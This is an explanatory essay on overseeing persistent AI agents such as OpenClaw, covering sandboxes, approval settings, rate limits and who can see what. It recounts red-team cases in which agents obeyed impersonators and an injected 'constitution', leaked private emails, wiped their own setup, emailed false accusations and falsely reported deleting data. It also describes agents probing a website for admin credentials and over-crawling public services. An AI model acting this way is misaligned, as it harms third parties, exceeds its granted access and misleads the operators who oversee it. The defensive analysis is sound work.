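# Monitoring and governing persistent AI agents on the open internet

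## What a persistent agent is and who can see what it does

A persistent agent is an AI system that keeps acting across many sessions, using stored memory and scheduled wake-ups, without a person starting each task. It may run for months on a rented server, with its own email address and accounts on code hosts and social networks, and exchange messages with people who have never heard of the person who set it up. Such agents drew wide attention in early 2026, when OpenClaw, a free and open-source program for running them, spread quickly.

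Most of the harm persistent agents can do is mundane, such as sending spam, publishing something defamatory, leaking a password, wasting money overnight by running in a loop, or probing a computer system that nobody asked them to touch. An incident is an event in which an agent's actions cause harm, and a near miss is an event in which they could have caused harm but didn't.

Four parties can notice or prevent an incident. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and could stop it. The model provider is the company whose language model the agent calls. A platform is a website or service on which the agent acts, such as a code host, a social network or a bank. The recipient is whoever gets the agent's email or reads its post.

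### The parts of an agent

A persistent agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a schedule. The model takes in text, returns text, and keeps nothing between calls, so the agent's persistence comes from the scaffold. OpenClaw is a scaffold. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University, describes it as a gateway that connects messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Discord to an AI coding agent. The lab runs several of these agents itself.

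*OpenClaw Architecture*, a technical walk-through on Substack, divides one turn of the agent into five steps. The scaffold loads the context (the session history and some files), calls the model, carries out any tool calls in the model's output, saves the changes, and then replies or stays silent. A tool call is a structured request, for instance to run a shell command or open a web page, and the scaffold feeds the result into the next prompt. So the scaffold, not the model, connects to the internet, using whatever passwords the operator has stored.

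An agent's memory is a folder of plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona and its boundaries, and USER.md the operator's preferences, and the scaffold loads all three at the start of every session. It also lists a dated file for each day's notes and MEMORY.md for facts worth keeping longer. The model's weights do not change, so when an agent appears to learn, it has edited a file. By the Bau Lab's account, it can edit any of these files, including its own instructions. Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and take it for an instruction. It is more dangerous here than in a chatbot because the agent may copy the text into a memory file, where the instruction can outlive the session.

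The schedule is also outside the model. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that the scheduler runs inside the gateway process and keeps starting jobs as long as that process is running. OpenClaw's *Automations* lists jobs that start at a set time, on a signal from another program, or when a Gmail message arrives. As OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* described it in May 2026, the scaffold woke the model every 30 minutes by default, around the clock, and prompted it to read a checklist and reply with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. The developers have since turned this "heartbeat" into an ordinary scheduled job, which OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* calls a proactive check. It still usually runs every 30 minutes, and the operator can disable it or permanently delete it.

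Other scaffolds have similar features. Nous Research's Hermes offers both a heartbeat and a durable scheduler, according to the developer's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. The scheduled tasks in Anthropic's desktop app run only while the app is open and the computer is awake, so a user can stop them by closing the laptop. That doesn't stop an OpenClaw gateway running on a server.

A persistent agent also has tools and accounts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* points out that OpenClaw involved no fundamental breakthrough in models. Its developers combined existing components and gave agents more access, mainly to identities and credentials, transactional data and the local machine. The agents send emails and make transactions in their owners' names.

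### One agent through a day

A hypothetical operator, a researcher, runs one OpenClaw agent on a rented virtual machine and has connected it to her email and a chat app.

At 3 in the morning the half-hourly check turns up a fault: the link to the mail server has crashed. The agent logs in again, edits the configuration, adds a line to its daily notes and reports nothing. The Bau Lab says that its own agents repaired an email link at that hour, without anyone asking. (Agents apparently helped to build the lab's page, so the anecdote deserves a little caution.)

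At 7:00 a job summarises the overnight updates and posts them to her chat. She reads this one.

Mid-morning, a stranger's email arrives and starts a separate run. The scaffold treats the run as unattended, which OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* defines as "no one is present to clarify or approve". The final reply must be the finished work, not a plan or a request for input. This is sensible, since a question at 4 a.m. would go unanswered, but it also pushes the agent to answer when asking might have been better. OpenClaw can hold a shell command until a person approves it, but if the operator once clicks "always allow" on a scheduled job, a standing approval covers the later runs.

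On Friday afternoon, the agent compiles the weekly report and sends it out. It does this under a standing order, an instruction that, according to OpenClaw's *Standing orders*, gives it "permanent operating authority" over a defined programme of work. That evening, it comments on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch.

By midnight the scaffold has run 48 scheduled checks on top of everything else. The operator has read perhaps three messages.

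### Why modest ability is enough for harm

Nothing in that day requires exceptional intelligence, and neither would most of the ways it could go wrong. Mira, one of the Bau Lab's agents, started by cold-emailing everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. A mail-merge program from the 1990s could have sent those emails, but a person would have had to choose the recipients and start the program.

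Part of the damage comes from how fast an agent can act. OpenClaw lets an operator schedule scripts that use the agent's tools, and the example in its documentation runs every hour with a limit of 50 tool calls per run. If each call sent one message, that job would send 1,200 messages a day, or 4,800 at the permitted maximum of 200 calls per run. A person making the same mistake by hand would lose interest or notice the angry replies long before sending that many.

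The agent also does not tire, and its built-in safeguards mostly detect technical failures rather than harmful actions. OpenClaw's scheduler switches off a job after repeated errors and notifies the owner, but it counts only crashes, timeouts and failed deliveries as errors. It treats a job that delivers an insulting email to the wrong person as a success. Recovery after an interruption also cannot undo outside effects that are already under way.

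Finally, nobody reads the agent's output before it is published. In the MJ Rathbun case, an agent published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer. Writing an angry blog post takes no unusual skill, and a human editor would have quickly caught this one.

It is much less clear how often small errors spread. The design explains why they can, and the Bau Lab's stories include a few that did, but those stories come from one group of enthusiasts who wanted to see what their agents would do.

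### Who can see and stop what

Each of the four parties has a different view of the agent and a different way to interrupt it.

| Party | Can see | Misses | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts to its own model and the model's outputs | Calls to other models, jobs that use no model, effects in the outside world | Its own model, by refusing requests or closing the account |
| Operator | Potentially everything: files, transcripts, tool calls, credentials | Whatever it does not look at, which is often most of it | The whole agent, by disabling jobs, shutting down the gateway or revoking passwords |
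| Platform | Requests and posts on its own service, and the account behind them | The prompt, the agent's purpose, its activity elsewhere | That account, address or post |
| Recipient | One message | Who sent it to whom else, and often whether a person wrote it | Further messages from that sender, by blocking it |

The model provider can see an agent's instruction files, recent history and the results of earlier tool calls, because the prompt includes them. But an operator can easily split this view among several providers. OpenClaw lets each job have its own model and list of fallbacks, which can mix several companies' models with one running on the operator's machine. If a provider cuts off an account, the work may therefore just move to the next model in the list. Some scheduled jobs run a plain command without calling a model, so no model provider sees them.

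The operator has by far the best evidence. OpenClaw by default keeps an activity log, which is a record of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Its scheduler records its runs, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that session logs on disk contain full conversation histories. The operator may also have the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, if the model provider returns it.

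An operator who has the log may not read it, and the designers meant the agent to be quiet. In the May 2026 version of OpenClaw, the results of a wake-up went to no outside channel by default, and the chat window hid the uneventful ones, though the transcript could still hold them. OpenClaw presented this as a way to surface what matters without spamming the user, and users would soon mute a scaffold that reported every check. But an operator who relies on the chat window learns only what the agent reports. Instead of reading everything, an operator can use a monitor, which is a rule, a statistical test or a second model that checks an agent's actions and raises alarms.

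Concentrating the evidence on the operator's machine also creates a security risk. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator per gateway, so anyone who gets into an installation exposed to the internet may be able to see and do much of what the operator can. The agent can also open files outside its working folder, which is only a default location, unless the operator turns on a sandbox (an enclosed computing environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach).

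Platforms and recipients see only the part of an agent's activity that reaches them. A code host can see that an account opened forty requests in an hour, but not that the same agent is also emailing the maintainers. Someone who receives one of those emails cannot tell whether it is a personal complaint or one of a thousand. Hosting companies have blunter control, because they can always switch off the machine an agent runs on. The Bau Lab's agents, for example, ran on virtual machines from the cloud company Fly.io.

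### The 2025 AI Agent Index

OpenClaw is unusually easy to inspect because its code and documentation are public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the broadest survey of what outsiders can learn about commercial agents. The researchers screened 95 candidates and kept 30 general-purpose products that could pursue a high-level goal with little supervision and had either a large public following or a significant developer. The set consists of twelve chat applications with tools, thirteen builders of business workflows and five browser agents, and does not include OpenClaw. For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields, covering matters from memory design to emergency stops, using only information that was public as of 31 December 2025. They did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments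 on only four of the 30 agents.

The gaps in disclosure are widest on safety. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* describes 13 of the agents as operating at frontier levels of autonomy. Developers disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of these: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. Test results for the underlying model are not a substitute. Leon Staufer, the lead author, argues in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that safety-critical behaviour also comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. OpenClaw's design supports his point, since the same model poses different risks when it has a different SOUL.md and a different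 set of passwords.

The Index's evidence is weaker than its claim that most agents do not disclose their AI nature by default. It found no documented default behaviour for 21 of 30 agents, but some of those may disclose anyway. The other nine do not necessarily all disclose, and the Index gives no figure for how many do. Makers of business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer. The Index also slightly overstates the problem when it says that website operators can no longer tell a human visitor from an agent or a scraper. The developers of seven agents published stable technical identifiers, and one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically. The claim is about right for the rest.

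The same caution applies to every number in the Index, because the counts measure what companies disclose. "None found" means that the researchers could not find public information, and a company may test thoroughly and publish nothing. The counts are good evidence that a customer or a regulator cannot check these products from the outside, but weak evidence about how the products behave.

In practice, operators may be much less able to see and stop what an agent does than they are in theory. Someone running OpenClaw has the transcripts on disk, but someone renting a commercial agent sees only what the vendor chooses to show. Detailed traces of the agent's actions were available for only 10 of the 30 agents. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that run autonomously had none.

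Responsibility for an agent is usually split along its supply chain. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent, but HubSpot's Breeze agents are more typical: OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the scaffold, and the business that buys the product writes the instructions and decides which actions need approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single entity bears clear responsibility for the result. Agents rely heavily on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so a fault in one could spread to many products at once, but a few companies are also well placed to watch a large share of the traffic. OpenClaw weakens that advantage because its operators can switch models at will. The Bau Lab's agents already run on a mixture of Claude and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

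## Sandboxes and default permissions

An operator who wants an agent to stay out of her tax folder can say so in AGENTS.md, which works as long as the model follows the instruction. She can also run the agent in a sandbox that doesn't contain the folder, so that the agent cannot open it whatever text the model produces.

Besides files, networks and credentials, a sandbox can limit which system commands an agent runs. Every program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, contact another computer or start a second program, and most sandboxes have the kernel block some of those requests. The kernel can't distinguish a password from other text, so the sandbox has to protect credentials by keeping whatever holds them out of the agent's reach. In OpenClaw's sandbox, for example, commands do not inherit the host machine's environment variables, where many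 programs keep their keys, and OpenClaw by default blocks the usual credential folders from being shared with the sandbox.

### Containers, virtual machines and lists of permitted sites

People use the word "sandbox" for several quite different enclosures.

| Enclosure | How it enforces the limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel gives a group of programs its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel, which the container shares with the host, and any folder the operator shares |
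| Virtual machine | A separate operating system runs on simulated hardware | Shared folders, and the internet unless something else blocks it |
| Operating-system sandbox | The host's kernel applies rules to one program and everything that program starts | Programs that run outside it |
| List of permitted websites | A proxy or firewall drops connections to any other address | Anything the agent can do on a permitted site |

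Operators often combine sandboxes with default permissions. Docker's *Sandbox Mode* describes an agent that runs inside a virtual machine, where it can read and write its working folder but only read its configuration folder. A bad command can still wreck the project in the working folder, but it can't rewrite the agent's configuration. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the company's sandboxes also block all outbound TCP traffic, including web traffic, unless a rule allows the destination. They close less obvious routes out of the sandbox too, for example by sending domain name lookups through a resolver that enforces the same policy.

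The last row of the table is the main concern for an agent on the open internet. A virtual machine protects the operator's laptop but not the people who receive the agent's emails. A list of permitted sites is more relevant, but it only controls which sites the agent can reach. If the list includes a code host, the agent can read whatever strangers have posted there and post whatever its account allows.

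### What OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex allow by default

OpenClaw's *Security* describes the product's defaults as conservative, which is a fair description of the ones that control who can reach the agent. In an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine. Most chat channels send unknown senders a pairing code instead of passing their messages on, and the agent responds only in groups on an approved list.

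The defaults make it somewhat hard for a stranger to reach the agent, but they do little to contain the agent's own mistakes once it is running. Sandboxing is off. Shell commands on the operator's machine run without approval prompts, a choice that OpenClaw calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". An agent with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and chat services.

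The sandbox is strict once an operator turns it on. The standard container has no network access and read-only system files, and the agent's tools use a separate workspace instead of its usual folder. OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* also lists the browser, the scheduler and Discord as tools that sandboxed sessions cannot use. Few persistent agents could do their jobs under those limits, so the operator will have to lift some of them and may well lift too many.

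Approval prompts are a separate control. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five settings for commands on the host machine:

- "deny" blocks every command.
- "allowlist" runs only commands that the operator has listed in advance.
- "ask" runs listed commands and prompts a person about the rest.
- "auto" runs listed commands and sends the rest to a second model, which can allow a command once, refuse it or refer it to a person.
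- "full", the default, runs commands without ordinary prompts.

By default, OpenClaw refuses a command that needs approval if nobody is available to answer. This is the right default for jobs that run overnight, though the operator may find work unfinished in the morning. An approval covers only what the person saw, so if a script changes between approval and launch, OpenClaw tries to detect the change and stop the run. Allowlists are easier to get wrong. For example, an entry for the Python interpreter allows any Python program unless the operator also restricts the arguments.

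Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an operating-system sandbox that the user turns on with a command. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* presents it as a replacement for approving commands one at a time. The user decides which files and network domains commands may access, and the operating system enforces those limits on every shell command and any program it starts. Without the sandbox, the main protection is the user's answer to each approval prompt.

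OpenAI's Codex has a preset that combines the two approaches. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* says the preset allows ordinary work inside the project folder, while a reviewer called Guardian checks attempts to use the network or write elsewhere. OpenClaw's developers modelled their "auto" setting on this in 2026 but kept no-prompt as the default. At launch, OpenClaw's reviewing model could approve only low-risk commands, one at a time. According to the documentation, it can now approve medium-risk ones too. It receives the command, its folder, the names (not the values) of environment variables and some technical analysis. That is probably enough to spot a command that would wipe a disk, but not to tell whether the operator wanted a particular email sent.

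The usual complaint about approval prompts is that people stop reading them and approve everything. Companies design their agent products as if this were true. OpenClaw's developers call the ask-first setting noisy for busy agents, and Anthropic offers its sandbox partly to reduce the number of prompts. These design choices are only weak evidence that users approve prompts without reading them, because a company would want fewer interruptions even if its customers read every prompt carefully.

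### *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of what persistent agents do with loose permissions. In February 2026, the Bau Lab and its collaborators set up six OpenClaw agents and let twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, memory files, access to a Discord server and unrestricted shell access. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The paper calls an agent's operator its "owner" and everyone else a "non-owner".

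The set-up was more permissive than OpenClaw recommends, mainly because strangers could talk to the agents directly on Discord. The default pairing codes and approved groups would probably have stopped many of the Discord attacks, but they would not have stopped the email attacks, because the agents fetched their mail with ordinary tools. The agents were also less independent than "persistent" suggests. People started most of their actions, and the agents rarely scheduled work for themselves. The study is therefore better evidence about whom agents obey than about what they do when left alone. It also gives no failure rates, because the researchers were looking for vulnerabilities and did not record every unsuccessful attempt.

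### Failures that tighter limits could have stopped

In Case 1, a researcher, Natalie, got Ash to agree to keep a made-up password secret, and later asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting an email. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its entire local email set-up, and did so after she approved twice. The reset cut off Ash's access to its mail, and its operator, Chris, had to reinstall the software by hand. A sandbox that made the email configuration read-only would have prevented this, as would an approval prompt sent to Chris rather than Natalie.

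In Case 8, which was worse, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and gave Ash orders. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of that conversation and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and persona files, changed its own name and handed over administrative access. A read-only workspace would have saved the files, but it would also have prevented Ash from updating its memory, and it would not have helped Ash identify the speaker. For that, Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the operator's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, which works on Discord but is harder to do on services without stable IDs.

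In Case 4, the researchers tried four ways of getting agents stuck in a loop. The first failed because Ash watched some files for about three minutes, saw no further changes and stopped. In the second, Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete. In the third, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin and posted its source code for comparison. In the fourth, a researcher told Ash and Flux to keep responding to each other. Shapira and colleagues first reported that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. That is a modest amount, roughly the length of a short novel. The later web version of the paper corrects the duration to about one hour, after which the agents shut down their own relay jobs. A container with a limit on processes would have restricted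 the scripts, and a spending cap is the simplest way to stop an exchange like the one between Ash and Flux.

In Case 5, a storage quota would have protected the rest of the machine but not the mail service. Natalie asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her, and each kept a growing file without telling the operator. She then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. Those ten attachments totaled roughly 100 MB, and each agent had 20 GB of storage, so the disk was almost certainly not full.

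### Failures through access the agents were meant to have

In Case 2, Ash leaked email records without having to escape a sandbox. A researcher named Aditya told Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders, subjects and internal IDs, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text as well, Ash sent the contents of nine unrelated emails. Ash was supposed to read its mail and answer people on Discord, so file permissions could not have blocked the leak without also blocking that work.

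Other non-owners had similar success. Natalie got Doug and Mira to list, create and transfer files on their servers, although none of this served their operator. The agents carried out most requests that didn't look harmful, but Case 3 shows that this test was shallow. The researchers had planted a Social Security number and bank details in the mailbox that Jarvis managed. Jarvis refused a direct request for the number, but disclosed it when Aditya asked for the email that contained it.

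In Case 7, the pressure was emotional. Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent, and one of them, Alex, rejected each of Ash's remedies as inadequate. Ash removed names from its memory, showed him a record of the changes, agreed to leave the server, and stopped responding to uninvolved users, but it refused to delete its whole memory file. After more than an hour, Chris told Ash that the server belonged to it and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash stayed.

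In Case 10, a researcher named Negev persuaded Ash to write a shared "constitution" for the Discord server and store a link to it in memory. The document was on GitHub, where Negev could keep editing it. Ash refused the new rules about half the time, but Negev reworded them after each refusal and Ash eventually complied every time. Ash removed researchers from the server, sent unauthorised emails and tried to talk other agents into shutting down. It also shared the link with another agent unprompted. A list of permitted websites would have helped only if it excluded GitHub, which an agent that works with code can hardly work without.

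Case 11 took place after the two weeks ended. Posing as Chris, Natalie told Ash about an invented emergency in which a named man was planning harm, and asked it to spread the word. Ash emailed its whole contact list and more. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but failed only because the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, participants were writing to Natalie about the message.

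Separate virtual machines did not isolate the agents from each other either, because they shared chat channels. Sometimes this was useful, as in Case 9, when Doug taught Mira how to download research papers from a site that blocks many automated visitors. But Ash used the same kind of channel to pass on Negev's link. A sandbox also has no effect on what the model provider does. In Case 6, the service behind Kimi K2.5 repeatedly cut off Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects with the message "unknown error".

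The false reports are perhaps the most awkward finding for an operator. A sandbox does not ensure that an agent's reports are true. Ash told Natalie that it had deleted the secret, but Chris checked the mailbox himself on the mail provider's website and could still see the email. Ash also told Alex that the record of his name was gone, although the name was still in the text of the current session.

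### The attacks that the agents resisted

Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which the agents resisted, at least in part. In Case 12, a researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents, hiding them in encoded text and in an image. The agent read both and refused. It then rejected more than fourteen variations on fake system commands. In Case 13, Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, even after Natalie explained that it was a harmless exercise. In Case 14, Jarvis refused to alter stored email records directly.

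The last two successes are less convincing. In Case 15, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their real operator, Andy, and warned that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents rejected the false story, but they checked it by asking the Discord account, and an impostor would have given them the same answer. In Case 16, Doug refused a suspicious file request from Natalie, Mira complied, and Doug then warned Mira about the pattern. Mira announced that it would stop complying, but the researchers could not find this commitment in its memory files, so it may not have outlasted the session.

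It is unclear how reassuring these refusals are. Several researchers failed to impersonate an operator before one of them succeeded, and an attacker on the open internet can try as many times as they like.

### When the sandbox is badly set up

The set-up in Case 14 nearly led to a failure. Jarvis shared storage with the mail server, so it could alter the records, and Aditya argued that this access meant Jarvis was supposed to alter them. Only Jarvis's refusal prevented the change. Separate storage would have prevented it without relying on Jarvis to refuse.

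Some weak set-ups come from a product's defaults. For example, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start because a component is missing or the system doesn't support it. A user who sees the warning can stop the program, but there may be nobody to read it when an agent runs overnight, so the operator should choose the setting that makes Claude Code stop with an error instead.

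OpenClaw has subtler gaps. The gateway always stays on the host, the agent can use any folder the operator shares with the container, with whatever access she granted, and a tool with "elevated" permission runs its commands outside the container. OpenClaw's shortest example of how to turn on sandboxing uses "non-main", one of three sandbox modes, which covers every session except the agent's main one. In the version the Bau Lab ran, the half-hourly wake-up was part of the main session, so an operator who copied that example could have sandboxed her group chats but left the unattended wake-ups with full access to the machine.

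A container can make an installation easier to reach. Unlike the ordinary installation, OpenClaw's container images accept outside connections by default, and the operator has to add authentication. Someone who picks the container for safety and skips that step may have put the gateway on the internet. Exposed gateways seem to be common. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of OpenClaw, cites a news report whose title gives a count of over 220,000 exposed installations. "Exposed" may mean only that strangers can reach the gateway, so the count doesn't show how many would have let them in.

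### Does a useful agent need broad access?

Many operators would object, with some reason, that an agent in a tight sandbox is hardly worth running. An agent that manages email has to send email, and much of the appeal of OpenClaw is that it can deal with problems its operator didn't foresee. The Bau Lab's agents could repair a broken mail link at night because they could edit the configuration, but much the same permissions let Ash wipe out its own email set-up.

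An agent's access can be narrow, separate from the operator's own machine and accounts, and revocable. Many tasks need less than the full account. An operator can, for example, let an agent read her Google Calendar without letting it change anything. On a personal computer, as Shapira and colleagues point out, OpenClaw would by default have access to all the local files, credentials and services. Ash was on a rented machine, so Chris was irritated by its reset but lost only a mail installation. Money can be kept separate too. *Your Agent, Their Asset* ran its experiments with a payment account in test mode, so no real funds could move. If an operator gives the agent its own tokens, she can cancel them without changing her own passwords.

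I find this reply convincing for files, credentials and payments, where the main loss from separating the agent is the operator's time. That loss probably explains a lot of careless set-ups, since someone who has spent an evening getting an agent to work will not be keen to start restricting it. The Bau Lab, for example, had to install several components by hand, and getting the agents their own email accounts took considerable human help.

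The case for sandboxes and narrower permissions is less convincing for communication. Cancelling Ash's email token after Case 11 would have stopped further messages, but not the one already in people's inboxes. Limiting Ash to its existing contacts would have reduced the audience for its accusation but still let it through. The MJ Rathbun agent published its attack despite running in a sandbox. For messages to strangers and public posts, the narrower permission that would help is to let the agent write drafts and have a person send them, though this gives up some of the independence operators wanted.

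## Rate limits and spending caps

An operator who lets her agent email strangers without approving each draft can still limit how many emails it sends. A rate limit caps how many actions an account, address or agent may take in a given time. A spending cap limits the total money or model usage an agent may consume. Both controls limit how often the agent can repeat a mistake, but neither checks what it writes.

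### The token bucket

Many services enforce rate limits with an algorithm called the token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits, not the tokens that models process. The software keeps a count of permits, with a capacity b and a refill rate r:

1. The count starts at b.
2. The software adds r permits per hour, but never lets the count rise above b.
3. When the agent tries to act, the software checks the count. If at least one permit is left, it removes one and allows the action.
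4. If no permit is left, it refuses the action or holds it until the next permit arrives.

The agent can take at most b + rt actions in any period of t hours, because the bucket holds at most b permits at the start and rt more arrive during the period. The capacity b limits the size of a sudden burst, and r limits the long-run rate. If r is zero, the bucket becomes a simple cap, and the agent gets b actions and then stops until a person adds more permits.

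An AI agent sent six emails within a minute to the blogger who writes AI Weirdness. If its operator had set a burst limit of b = 3 and a refill rate of r = 2 per hour for outgoing email, the first three would have gone out at once, the fourth about half an hour later, and the sixth after an hour and a half. While the operator slept for eight hours, the agent could have sent at most 3 + 2 × 8 = 19 emails. Without the limit, at six a minute, it could have sent 2,880.

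Nineteen emails are still too many if they all go to one person. A second bucket for each recipient, with a capacity of one and a refill of one per day, would have held back five of the six emails. But it would have done little about Mira, the Bau Lab agent that cold-emailed everyone in the lab, because a per-recipient limit allows one email to each person, so an operator needs an overall limit as well as a per-recipient one.

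The rate limit also has to be enforced somewhere the agent can't change it. The Bau Lab's agents could edit their own instruction files. An agent with a shell may also have several ways to send an email, so counting emails at the mail provider is more reliable than counting them in the scaffold's email tool. If the scaffold returns an error when the agent reaches the limit, the model may treat it as a fault and try another route. A queue avoids this, but it will eventually send the whole batch unless somebody checks it. Pausing the job and notifying the operator is usually safer.

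### What to count and who can count it

| Unit | Who can set the limit | Where the count goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Platform or mail provider | One operator can open several accounts, and several agents can share one |
| Network address | Any website | A sender can change address, and many users can share one |
| Agent | Operator | Every additional agent gets a fresh allowance |
| Operator | Model provider, or a platform that knows its customers | An operator can split the work among several companies |
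| Money | Operator, model provider, bank or card company | Many harmful acts cost almost nothing |
| Model tokens | Operator or model provider | A short message uses few, and some scheduled jobs use none |

Websites often can identify a crawler only by its IP address, so a crawler that uses a hundred addresses gets a separate request allowance for each one. Many maintainers of open-source software have seen AI crawlers rotate their addresses to avoid detection, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI.

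If n agents each have their own bucket, together they can take n(b + rt) actions. Forty agents with the email limit above could send 760 emails overnight without any of them exceeding its allowance. An operator who runs more than one agent therefore needs a shared bucket as well.

Spending caps work best as limits on purchases. An agent with a prepaid card holding $100 can't buy a $2,000 sofa, even if a web page persuades it to try. The cost of running the model is separate and is a much weaker indicator of harm.

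### Forty agents on Epoch AI's website

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, in October 2026 the AI safety company Trajectory Labs told agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The agents had a standing instruction never to stop or give up. About 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's website for administrator credentials and evaluation logs. Trajectory Labs later acknowledged that it should have asked Epoch AI's permission first.

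Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, without accessing any private data. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* dates the first to 20 October. Epoch AI's staff noticed the traffic and opened a message line for the agents to write to them. In three hours, the agents reportedly sent 487 messages on that line and 36,411 requests to a decoy endpoint, an address set up to trap automated requests. The 36,411 requests don't include traffic to the rest of the site.

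The requests to the decoy averaged 3.4 a second, or about five a minute from each of the 40 agents, a pace that a person clicking quickly through a website could match. A bucket for each agent with a capacity of 20 and a refill of ten a minute would never have run out. A single bucket for the whole group, with a capacity of 100 and a refill of one a second, would have been empty in about 42 seconds. Over the three hours, it would have allowed at most 10,900 requests, less than a third of what the agents sent.

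These figures assume the agents were equally busy. Some probably sent far more requests than others, and a per-agent limit might have caught those. The number of agents is also a little uncertain, because Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives 80 for the tests but doesn't break that number down by event. If all 80 were active in those three hours, the average falls to about 2.5 requests a minute per agent.

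Trajectory Labs was in the best position to set a group limit because it knew that all the agents belonged to one experiment. Google could have limited the experiment's calls to its model, but it could not have directly limited the agents' requests to Epoch AI. Epoch AI could have capped all traffic to the decoy without knowing who sent it. A cap would have reduced the load, but it would also have reduced the evidence, since leaving the decoy open helped researchers understand what the agents were trying to do. Most websites have no reason to accept extra load in order to collect such evidence.

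For an impossible task, a cap on total requests is better than a limit on their rate, because an agent told never to give up will keep going at whatever pace the limit permits. If Trajectory Labs had allowed each agent 200 requests in total, the 40 agents would have stopped after 8,000. The cap would not have made the experiment safe, because some of the agents tried to attack the site's database and could have succeeded within their first 200 requests. There were further events after the two organisations agreed to move the tests to a copy of the site, and Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

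### 16,000 requests in ten weeks

Agents queried UNCTADstat, the public statistics portal of the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development, far more slowly. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* describes an analysis by independent researcher Rowan Howard-Jones, who found more than 16,000 scans between 13 April and 19 June 2026. He considered it "highly likely" that OpenAI had operated the agents. Some requests carried labels such as CHATGPTTEST1, but anyone can add such a label to a request. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings but has not confirmed that the agents were its own.

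Over those 68 days, the agents averaged about 235 requests a day, or one every six minutes. Epoch AI's decoy received that many in 70 seconds. An economist downloading tables for a paper could easily make more than 235 requests in an afternoon, so a daily limit low enough to catch the agents would also block some of the portal's intended users. A quota of 5,000 requests a month would have caught the agents after about three weeks. But the portal's API keys, the codes programs use to request data, were publicly exposed, so a count for each key could have combined the agents' requests with other users' requests. Because 235 a day is an average, the agents may also have had a few very busy days, on which an hourly limit would have worked.

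The agents kept guessing after their requests failed, which was probably more worrying than the number of requests. The information was public, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries* notes that nobody has confirmed any data theft or breach. A website can set a much lower limit for failed requests than for successful ones, much as a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords. People rarely send 50 malformed requests in a day, but a program that guesses can send that many in a minute.

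OpenAI told TechCrunch, as relayed by Fakti.bg, that it is investigating the most serious incidents first and treats excessive requests to websites as lower-risk. That ranking is fair for a few hundred requests a day to a statistics portal, but high volume can do damage. In *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation attributes millions of automated API requests to agents it believes OpenAI operated. The agents also crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets users search a large database of facts. The foundation thinks the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May.

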